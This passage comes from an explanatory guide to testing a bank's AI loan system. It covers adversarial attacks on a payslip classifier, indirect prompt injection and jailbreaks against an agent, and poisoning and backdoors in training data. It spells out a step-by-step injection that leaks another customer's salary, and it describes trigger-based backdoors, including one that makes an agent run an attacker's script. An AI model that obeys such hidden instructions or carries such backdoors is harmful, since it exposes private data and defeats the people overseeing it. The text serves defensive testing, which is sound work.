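Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99 it gives 2.326, because 99% of the area under a bell curve lies to the left of the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. With *s* = 0.5, the certified radius *R* is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

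The proof works because a change to the scan shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a change of length ‖*d*‖ lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*d*‖/*s*), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A change of length 1.0 would leave the winner with at least 63% of the votes. At 1.16 the share could fall to one half, so the guarantee ends there. The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works inside.

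Testers have to estimate *p* by sampling, and they use a cautious lower bound in the formula. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, 500 payslips would take about 15 hours, which is acceptable for a test, but checking every upload this way would be too slow.

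More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 37% of images at a radius of 1.0, with ordinary accuracy of 57%. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. The trade-off would probably be worse for payslips. Noise with *s* = 0.5, half the range from black to white, would hide the small print and the faint traces of editing that the classifier detects.

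A radius of 1.16 is also very small on a page. Turning two pixels from black to white is a change of length 1.41, which is outside the radius. A rotation of one degree moves the edges of most letters, and a printed patch, such as a fake stamp, covers thousands of pixels. The certificate covers neither of these changes, nor the usual per-pixel budget, because changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale scan by 8 levels is a change of length about 7. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise cannot certify anything beyond this radius without further assumptions about the classifier. Researchers have since certified regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but the bank would still have to know in advance which changes a forger might make.

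*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same as for the unaltered input. If the bank's classifier already labels a forgery as genuine, the certificate guarantees that wrong label. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie so that the system declines to answer. The scan would then go to a loan officer, who may have little time to check it.

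### An altered payslip

The bank can't learn from published results how its own classifier would do. In one of the closer studies, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023), the task was to sort 1,000 scans into 16 types, such as emails and advertisements. A classifier can often recognise those types from the layout, but layout may not help it detect a forged salary, which can differ from the real one by a single digit.

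The bank's engineers make 500 forged payslips. (All results here are illustrative.) The classifier labels 480 of them "altered" and misses 20. The testers then attack the 480 with a budget of 8/255, trying to make the classifier label them "genuine".

| Attack | Labelled genuine, out of 480 |
|---|---|
| Random noise within the budget | 4 |
| Gradient-based | 170 |
| Query-only | 220 |
| Gradient-based, corrected | 340 |
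| At least one of these | 360 |

The third row should concern the testers because an attack that didn't use the classifier's weights succeeded more often than one that did. They look for a step that hides the gradient and find that the upload page reduces each scan to 16 shades of grey before the classifier receives it. They then calculate the gradient as if that step left the scan unchanged, and the attack that uses the weights succeeds twice as often. If they had stopped after the second row, they would have reported less than half of the classifier's vulnerability.

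Of the 120 payslips that never pass as genuine, 24 become "unreadable" under some attack and 96 stay "altered" throughout. Robust accuracy on the forged payslips is therefore 96 out of 500, or 19%, and the attack success rate is 360 out of 480, or 75% of the payslips attacked. The bank should report both, along with the budget and the attacker's access. The testers should also repeat the attacks with smaller and larger budgets, including 32/255. If success does not approach 100% when the budget is very large, the attack is still flawed.

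The testers then try changes that a pixel budget doesn't measure. They rotate the scans slightly, crop them, blur them and photograph them with a phone. They also try patches. Pintore and colleagues confined some of their changes to one area of an invoice, where they could pass for a stamp, watermark or logo. A forger who uploads a file controls the patch's exact size and position, whereas a patch on a road sign has to work from many angles and distances. For the assistant, *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides six combinations of changes to a document's layout, text and pixels. These tests cover how the assistant processes a document's appearance and text, and instructions hidden in a payslip need separate tests.

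Retraining might raise the 19%, but probably not enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if a model resisted 95% of attempts, an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. The bank can make this harder by limiting uploads per applicant and never showing the classifier's scores, although a forger with a good substitute model can test forgeries on that instead. Checking the salary with the employer would be better, because changing the pixels doesn't affect the employer's answer.

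## Testing language models and agents against malicious instructions

The bank's assistant reads the same payslips as the classifier, but an applicant may be able to mislead it with a sentence in plain English instead of calculated pixel changes. Testers therefore search for wording that misleads the assistant, and they have to check what it does with its tools as well as what it writes.

### Data and instructions in one sequence

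Before each step, the software that runs the bank's assistant joins the system prompt, the loan officer's request, the text of the uploaded files and the results of earlier database queries into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a system prompt more weight than a document. But the model learns this tendency in training, much as the classifier learns to label forgeries "altered", and an unusual input can defeat it.

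Developers can't solve the problem by making the model ignore documents, because the assistant has to read a payslip to report the salary. Honest documents also often contain sentences that look like instructions. A corrected payslip may tell the reader to disregard the previous week's, and the assistant should do so. Whether such a sentence is information to use or an order to refuse depends on its meaning and author, which the model has to infer from the text.

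Attackers exploit this by imitating the parts of the sequence that carry authority. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a public competition in attacking AI agents. One of the most common strategies was to write text that looked like a new system prompt, and variants of it worked against every model. Other competitors imitated the model's own reasoning, as if it had already approved the request, or made it seem that a new session had begun.

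### From a payslip to a database query

Suppose an applicant wants another customer's salary. An indirect prompt injection could go through the loan system as follows.

1. The applicant adds a line of white text to a payslip and uploads it. The line directs the assistant to look up the other customer and put the salary in the decision letter.
2. The bank's software extracts all the text from the file, including the white line, and adds it to the model's input.
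3. A loan officer opens the application and asks the assistant for a draft decision.
4. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the query tool and the customer to look up.
5. The bank's software runs the query. The model only produces text, so this is where the hidden line leads to an action.
6. The software adds the customer's record to the model's input, and the model copies the salary into the draft letter.
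7. The officer, who may have 96 seconds for the whole application, approves the letter and the bank sends it.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated similar attacks on Google's Gemini assistant by hiding instructions in emails and calendar invitations. When the recipient later asked Gemini about their messages or events, the instructions could make it switch on a household appliance or reveal the recipient's location through a web browser. After Google added defences, the researchers judged that the risk had fallen to between very low and medium.

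Documents that a system retrieves from its own archive can also contain malicious instructions, but testing those documents belongs with the checks for poisoned data.

### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get round the restrictions the model's developer has set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for an attack in which an outsider diverts the system from what its user wants. A loan officer who talks the assistant into writing a fake reference from an employer is jailbreaking it. The applicant who put instructions in white text is carrying out a prompt injection, and the officer is one of the victims.

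The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less clear when a user types instructions that override those of the company running the system. OpenAI calls this direct prompt injection, and other developers might call it a jailbreak. The bank can avoid arguing over the term by recording who the attacker is and whose instructions the attack overrides.

Testers can judge much of the harm from a jailbreak by reading the output, because the harm is often in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon. But to test for injection, they need simulated tools, data that belongs to someone else and a user with a legitimate task.

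Testers also need to define what counts as a successful attack before they start. Shortly after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### Building the test

Each test case needs a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place where the attacker can put text. AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates workplace tools such as email and messaging, combines these and automatically checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The bank could build its own version from invented loan applications and a copy of its database filled with fictional customers. In these tests, the attacker might try to obtain another customer's record, place that customer's salary in a letter or get the agent to recommend a loan that the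 bank's rules forbid.

Testers should also vary the conversation around the injection, because an applicant doesn't know what the loan officer will type. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, testers construct an injection and then measure its success across many conversation histories that the attacker has not seen. An injection that works with most wordings of the officer's request is more dangerous than one that works with only a single wording.

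Testers then set an attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets at each case, and decide what the attacker sees after each try. These choices can change the result as much as the pixel budget does for a classifier. A test might show the attacker every tool call, whereas a real applicant sees only the bank's reply. Showing the tool calls is still the safer choice, because the applicant may be able to rent the same language model and practice on it.

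Finding a successful wording differs from finding a successful pixel change because testers can make a pixel slightly lighter, but can't change a word by a small amount and expect a small change in the output. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard gradient-based method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. They considered gradient-based methods unreliable and mostly used two other methods.

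One was an automated search in which a language model proposed eight new versions of an injection at a time, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search built on promising versions. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model's weights changed to favour wording that earned high scores. For each case, Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts. They also gave the attacking model the description of the defence from the paper that proposed it.

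People should attack the system as well. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds could try each case and only one had to succeed. Even so, a bank that had run only the automated search would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

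Scoring should start with the log of tool calls and the state of the test database, because an assistant may write an ordinary letter after requesting a stranger's record, or claim to have sent data that it never sent. Another language model can help judge the text, but attackers can fool that model too. In one of the reinforcement-learning tests, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it and revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

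The testers should also record whether the assistant completed the officer's task, because an assistant that refused to process any payslip would get a perfect security score but be useless to the bank.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although developers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. The developers had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose methods that took no account of the defence.

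The table shows six of the defences against prompt injection. The rates are shares of attacked cases from a set of 80 that Nasr and colleagues took from AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
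| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The defences against jailbreaks did no better. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist harmful requests, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried.

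Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter. MELON relies on the assumption that if an agent makes the same tool call without the user's request, the call must have come from text the agent read. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only during the normal run. Even without that knowledge, the search found some such injections by chance.

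Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step that company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. This helps explain why the classifiers missed them, since business documents may contain legitimate instructions in nearly the same words.

The study has limitations when applied to the bank. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they gave the automated search the classifiers' confidence scores, which few real applicants would see. They also ran their tests in 2025, and newer models resist injection better. All 12 defences relied on a model or a classifier to recognise or resist the attack, and none restricted what the system could do, so the results are not evidence against defences that assume the attack will succeed.

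### A public competition

Zou and colleagues tested agents as a company might deploy them, with tools, memory and written policies. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked directly, for example by persuading a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, or indirectly, for example by putting malicious entries in a log file that an agent reads. Automated judges gave a first verdict, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute.

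The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report a success rate of 12.7%, which they calculate by dividing by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. A supplier could honestly quote either rate for the same competition.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own attacks, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the result is still a concern for the bank because its assistant routinely reads files from strangers.

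The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt per scenario got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These figures measure how often attacks that have already worked on one model also work on others. Attacks carried over best between models from the same developer, and those that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones.

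Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to prompt injection, so buying a more capable model would not reliably have solved the problem. Additional reasoning before an answer had no consistent effect. These findings date from spring 2025, before developers did much of their work on resisting injection.

### What suppliers reported in 2026

The bank rents its language model, so before running its own tests it will probably read the supplier's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. The attack success rates in these cards depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded.

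The table adds results for a browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, taken from VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 card. The safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model and setting | What the rate covers | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
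| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Each attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Each attempt | On | 0.5% |

All five rows are for models with extended reasoning on. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test environments. The bank should therefore ask which settings a supplier used and whether they match its own.

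Later models did better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, the kind of model a bank might use to process hundreds of files a day.

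A model that resists prompt injection may still comply with a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. But in agent tests without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained through self-play. In results from August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, 3.77% of attempts succeeded. The bank can't rank the two suppliers by comparing the 3.77% with Anthropic's 2.0%, because OpenAI's figure is a share of single attempts, Anthropic's allows 15 attempts, and the attacks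 were different.

The figures also go out of date quickly. By 11 November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was already reviewing the card for Anthropic's next model. If the supplier replaces the model behind the bank's assistant, the bank needs the new card and has to repeat its own tests.

### Training the model

Developers can train a model on examples of injections and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with Gemini, using injections from an automated attacker that tried to obtain sensitive information. It reported that attacks succeeded much less often after the training, with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

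Training costs the bank little because the supplier does it, but it can only reduce the number of successful attacks. SecurityWeek reported that, in a simulated email task, an automated search succeeded in 99.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 and in 53.6% against the trained Gemini 2.5. The extra effort an attack then takes may be enough to deter a forger who wants a small loan, but it is poor protection for a database that holds every customer's salary.

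### Filtering inputs and outputs

Filters check text before it reaches the model or leaves the system. Google uses classifiers to look for injections and removes suspicious links from Gemini's output. Links are a risk because an attacker can have the assistant write stolen data into a web address. If the user's browser opens the address, the data goes to the attacker's server.

A filter is easy to add to a rented model and stops careless attackers, but its main drawback is false alarms. Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers could not have caught many of the successful injections without flagging considerably more harmless text, and their false-alarm rates were already higher than those of the other defences. Developers also accept false alarms in filters against jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, said that the classifiers for cybersecurity misuse on Fable 5.1 would continue to block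 some harmless requests.

Adding more filters doesn't remove the weakness. Nasr and colleagues bypassed combinations of filters, because an attacker can search for wording that passes every filter and still misleads the model.

### Limiting what the system can do

The limits on the system that David C recommended are based on the assumption that an injection will sometimes work. Ordinary software enforces them, so they hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

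The simplest limit is to give the assistant only the access it needs, which specialists call least privilege. If the query tool can read only the open application, no wording in a payslip can give the assistant access to another customer's record, because the bank's software sets the application number and the database doesn't process the payslip. This restriction also makes the assistant less useful. If two spouses apply separately and one application refers to the other, the officer has to look up the second file herself.

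Human approval suits actions that are rare and serious. Before the assistant sends an email or changes a record, the software pauses for a person to confirm or refuse. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and content of the email as the software will send it, because an assistant under an attacker's control may describe the action falsely. If the assistant asked for permission three times per application and each answer took 15 seconds, the busy loan officer would spend 45 of her 96 seconds on confirmations, and she would probably start approving them without reading.

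The bank can also separate trusted from untrusted text. One model receives the officer's request and chooses which tools to use, but has no access to the uploaded files. A second model reads the payslip and has no tools. It can return only an employer's name, a date and a salary, and the software checks that the salary is a number. A hidden line in the payslip could still make the second model report the wrong salary, but it could not cause a database query. Because the employer's name is free text, the software should keep it away from the model that chooses the tools. With this design, the assistant can no longer react to unexpected information in a document, such as a note that the applicant has changed jobs.

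All these limits depend on correct settings. SuperAlign describes a demonstration by researchers at the security firm PromptArmor, in which a hidden instruction in a file made Anthropic's Claude Cowork send out private data. The product ran in a sandbox, but the data left through a connection that the sandbox allowed. Testers should therefore ask what an attacker could send through each permitted connection.

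A contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025 gives some support for combining defences. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, which needed only a simple bypass, but only about 34% solved the last one. The paper attributes the difficulty to defences that took several steps to defeat. The last task may also have had fewer serious attempts, since tired players drop out. The combined defences still failed against about a third of the players within ten days.

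### Testing the bank's assistant

The bank's testers prepare 20 application files and allow 50 attempts per file for each attacker's goal. They test the assistant without added defences, then with a filter on uploads, and finally with a query tool limited to the open application. (All results are illustrative.)

| Result, out of 20 files | No added defence | Filter | Limited query tool |
|---|---|---|---|
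| Assistant requests another customer's record | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Database returns the record | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Draft letter contains the other customer's salary | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Draft recommends a loan the bank's rules forbid | 12 | 8 | 12 |

Without added defences, the assistant obtained another customer's record for 14 files but put the salary in only 11 letters. Testers who read only the letters would have missed the other three cases. The filter made every kind of success less frequent, but each still occurred. It also flagged 3% of genuine payslips, which at 900 scans a day would mean up to 27 more for the staff to check.

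With the limited query tool, the model followed the injected instructions just as often, but the database refused every resulting request. The tool should log these refusals, since a request for a stranger's record is a strong sign that a file contains hidden instructions.

Limiting the tool did not change the result in the last row, because recommending loans is the assistant's job and the attacker needs no further access. The bank could move that decision out of the model. Once the employer has confirmed the salary, ordinary code would compare it with the lending rules, and the assistant would only draft the explanation. A hidden line might still make the letter misleading, but it could not change the result of the comparison.

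## Testing training data and bought-in components for tampering

The altered payslips and hidden instructions in the earlier tests reach the loan system while it is in use. An attacker can also tamper with the data or components engineers use to build the system, months before it is in use. The system may then still do well in all those tests, because the testers don't know which input triggers the behaviour the attacker planted.

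### How tampered data and models get in

Developers first train a large language model on text from the public web, a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can post a comment online can try to add to that text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then replaced the comments in copies of those pages with their own text. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacements, and the filters of an open training set passed 5.5% of those.

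Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which software could do. But the researchers posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate may not account for some spam protections, and other developers may filter more strictly. Advertisements would not work, because the archive stores each page before its advertisements load.

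After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples. The bank's labelled scans are fine-tuning data for the image model it downloaded. Some systems also learn from their users. If the bank adds its loan officers' corrections to the classifier's training data, anyone who can influence those corrections can influence the classifier. ETSI therefore requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback.

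A retrieval store, an archive that a system searches while in use, needs a different test. If the bank lets the assistant search past applications for similar cases, a payslip with hidden instructions could resurface months later when the assistant handles a stranger's application. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it works as soon as the document is in the archive and ends when someone deletes it. Testers can plant a marked document containing instructions in a copy of the archive and ask the loan officers' usual questions. They should count both how often the search returns the document and how often the assistant follows its instructions. The bank can make the search return such documents less often by controlling what enters the archive, and can limit the damage from followed instructions by restricting the assistant's tools.

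Finally, whoever trained the public image model, or gained access to it later, could have tampered with its weights. Every company that builds on the model would then inherit the problem.

### Lower quality and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. If someone swaps the labels on thousands of the bank's scans, the classifier's accuracy falls and an ordinary test reveals it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this in language models by corrupting a controlled share of the training text. The loss of quality on clean text followed an approximate power law:

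Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Performance falls less when the poisoned share is smaller, so an attacker who uses very little poison is unlikely to cause a noticeable drop.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model learns to answer factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some of the training examples, the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question and the answer agrees with the user. The trained model says the capital of Peru is Lima, unless the prompt begins with those words and suggests Quito. A working backdoor of this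 kind succeeds on nearly every prompt with the trigger, while accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

For the bank's classifier, the trigger could be a small grey square in the corner of a payslip. None of the 500 forged payslips in the classifier test has such a square, so the result would be the same with or without the backdoor. Adding 5,000 more ordinary forgeries to the test would not reveal it.

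Poisoning can also change how a model treats one group without a secret trigger, as in the case of the broker and the florists. If florists make up 1% of applicants, overall accuracy will hardly change, so the bank's analyst compares scores separately for each trade.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

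Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers). The training text for each model was usually about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. To make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They measured how much the perplexity of the models' output rose when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

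The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

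The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading ones, and the study does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

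### Backdoors that make an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent that types commands on a computer downloads and runs an attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, about 500,000 documents, and did all later training on clean data. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

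| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived the clean training, and larger models were more vulnerable. But when Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, still ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the rate was only 1.4%. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string, and they did not test smaller amounts of poison with the more effective file path.

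The wording of the poison also mattered. The results in the table come from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. When the documents imitated conversations with an agent, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, with the poison having less effect on larger models after fine-tuning on clean data. The form of their poison may help explain this, as they used short questions and answers that favoured one company over another.

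The number of poisoned examples does not always matter more than their share. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a chosen person, country or religion. Their attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000.

The bank therefore can't take a safe number of tampered records from the literature, but it can measure one for its own classifier. Testers add a grey square to 10, 50 and then 250 forged payslips, label them "genuine" in a copy of the training data, and retrain the classifier each time. They count how many new forgeries with the square pass. If 50 were enough, a rule that no broker may supply more than 1% of the training records would be too loose once the bank had 5,000 records, so the bank should limit the number of records from each broker as well as the share.

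### Provenance records and hashes

ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from (its provenance), how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

If a researcher reports that a website carried poisoned pages in March, a developer with dated records can check whether it copied the site's pages in March or in January. The address alone would not show this, because an attacker can buy an expired web address that a dataset still lists and put new content there. For each scan, the bank should record the broker, the date and the officer who approved the label, in case it ever has to remove poisoned records.

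Provenance records do not detect poisoned data, and they can make it look trustworthy if it came from a trusted source. They can still help before training. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering a page's comments separately from its main text and giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight in a model file produces a different code. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release, so that others can check that their copies are authentic. The bank would calculate the hash of its downloaded image model and compare it with the published one. This catches a file that someone swapped or altered after the developer published the hash. It misses anything the developer put in the file, and an attacker who takes over the developer's account can publish a matching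 hash for a tampered file.

### Data filters and anomaly detection

Filters remove suspicious examples before training, and they can work very well against known attacks. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that found every poisoned example in all 16 settings tested. But results vary widely between filters. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned datasets that combine images and text. The new filter it proposes caught at least 90% of the poison in each dataset, while three existing filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. If the bank buys a filter, its testers should try to design poison that gets past it, as they would with a filter against prompt injection.

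Draganov and colleagues did this with poison that contains nothing visibly suspicious. In one example, they told a language model to admire Ronald Reagan and to answer general questions briefly, then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to him. The remaining answers were short and ordinary, such as a temperature conversion. Other models trained on them still came to favour Reagan, perhaps because models share associations between subtle habits of wording and particular people.

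Two filters that caught every example of a standard backdoor flagged less than 6% of this poisoned data, about the same rate as for clean data. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named Reagan when asked about its favourites, after training on data that Draganov and colleagues had treated in different ways.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Answers naming Reagan |
|---|---|
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 80% |
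| Filtering by a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked | 64% |
| Having another model reword every answer | 60% |

In these experiments, every training example was poisoned. That would be unrealistic for the bank's own scans, but it could happen if the bank bought a complete dataset from a dishonest supplier.

Anomaly detection looks for records that differ statistically from the rest, so the bank does not have to know what the poison looks like. It should catch a broker who submits 300 applications from florists in a week. It may miss one who submits three a week for two years, and it will also flag honest customers with unusual jobs. Draganov and colleagues tried four methods that convert each example into a list of numbers and look for outliers or suspicious clusters. After filtering, the attack still succeeded in 30% to 82% of answers, depending on the method and the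 target. Once the model is in use, the bank could still notice a sudden rise in loans to florists in its logs.

### Backdoor scanning and repeated evaluations

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that examines the finished model instead of its data. The scanner relies on a backdoored model's tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It prompts the model with the markers that normally open a conversation, collects the text the model produces and searches that text for possible triggers. It then ranks these candidates, partly by whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

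Microsoft reports few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when the memorisation step was tested on a model that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only 1 of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. Triggers can also be harder to find than a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

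Microsoft's scanner would not cover either of the bank's outside models. It needs a model's weights, and the supplier of the assistant's language model keeps those to itself. The bank's downloaded model classifies images, and Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models. For the classifier, testers can use the gradient method to search for one small mark that gets almost any forged payslip labelled "genuine". If a very small mark is enough, that suggests a backdoor, although patches added to an image can fool ordinary classifiers too.

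ETSI also requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This catches a model that performs worse than its supplier claims, or a file that contains the wrong version, but it is poor at catching backdoors. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

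### Tampered models on Hugging Face

Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from malware, which is malicious code in the files around them. Malware doesn't have to be trained into the model, and the bank's ordinary security staff already know how to look for it. But a model file can also contain material that is neither weights nor a conventional program.

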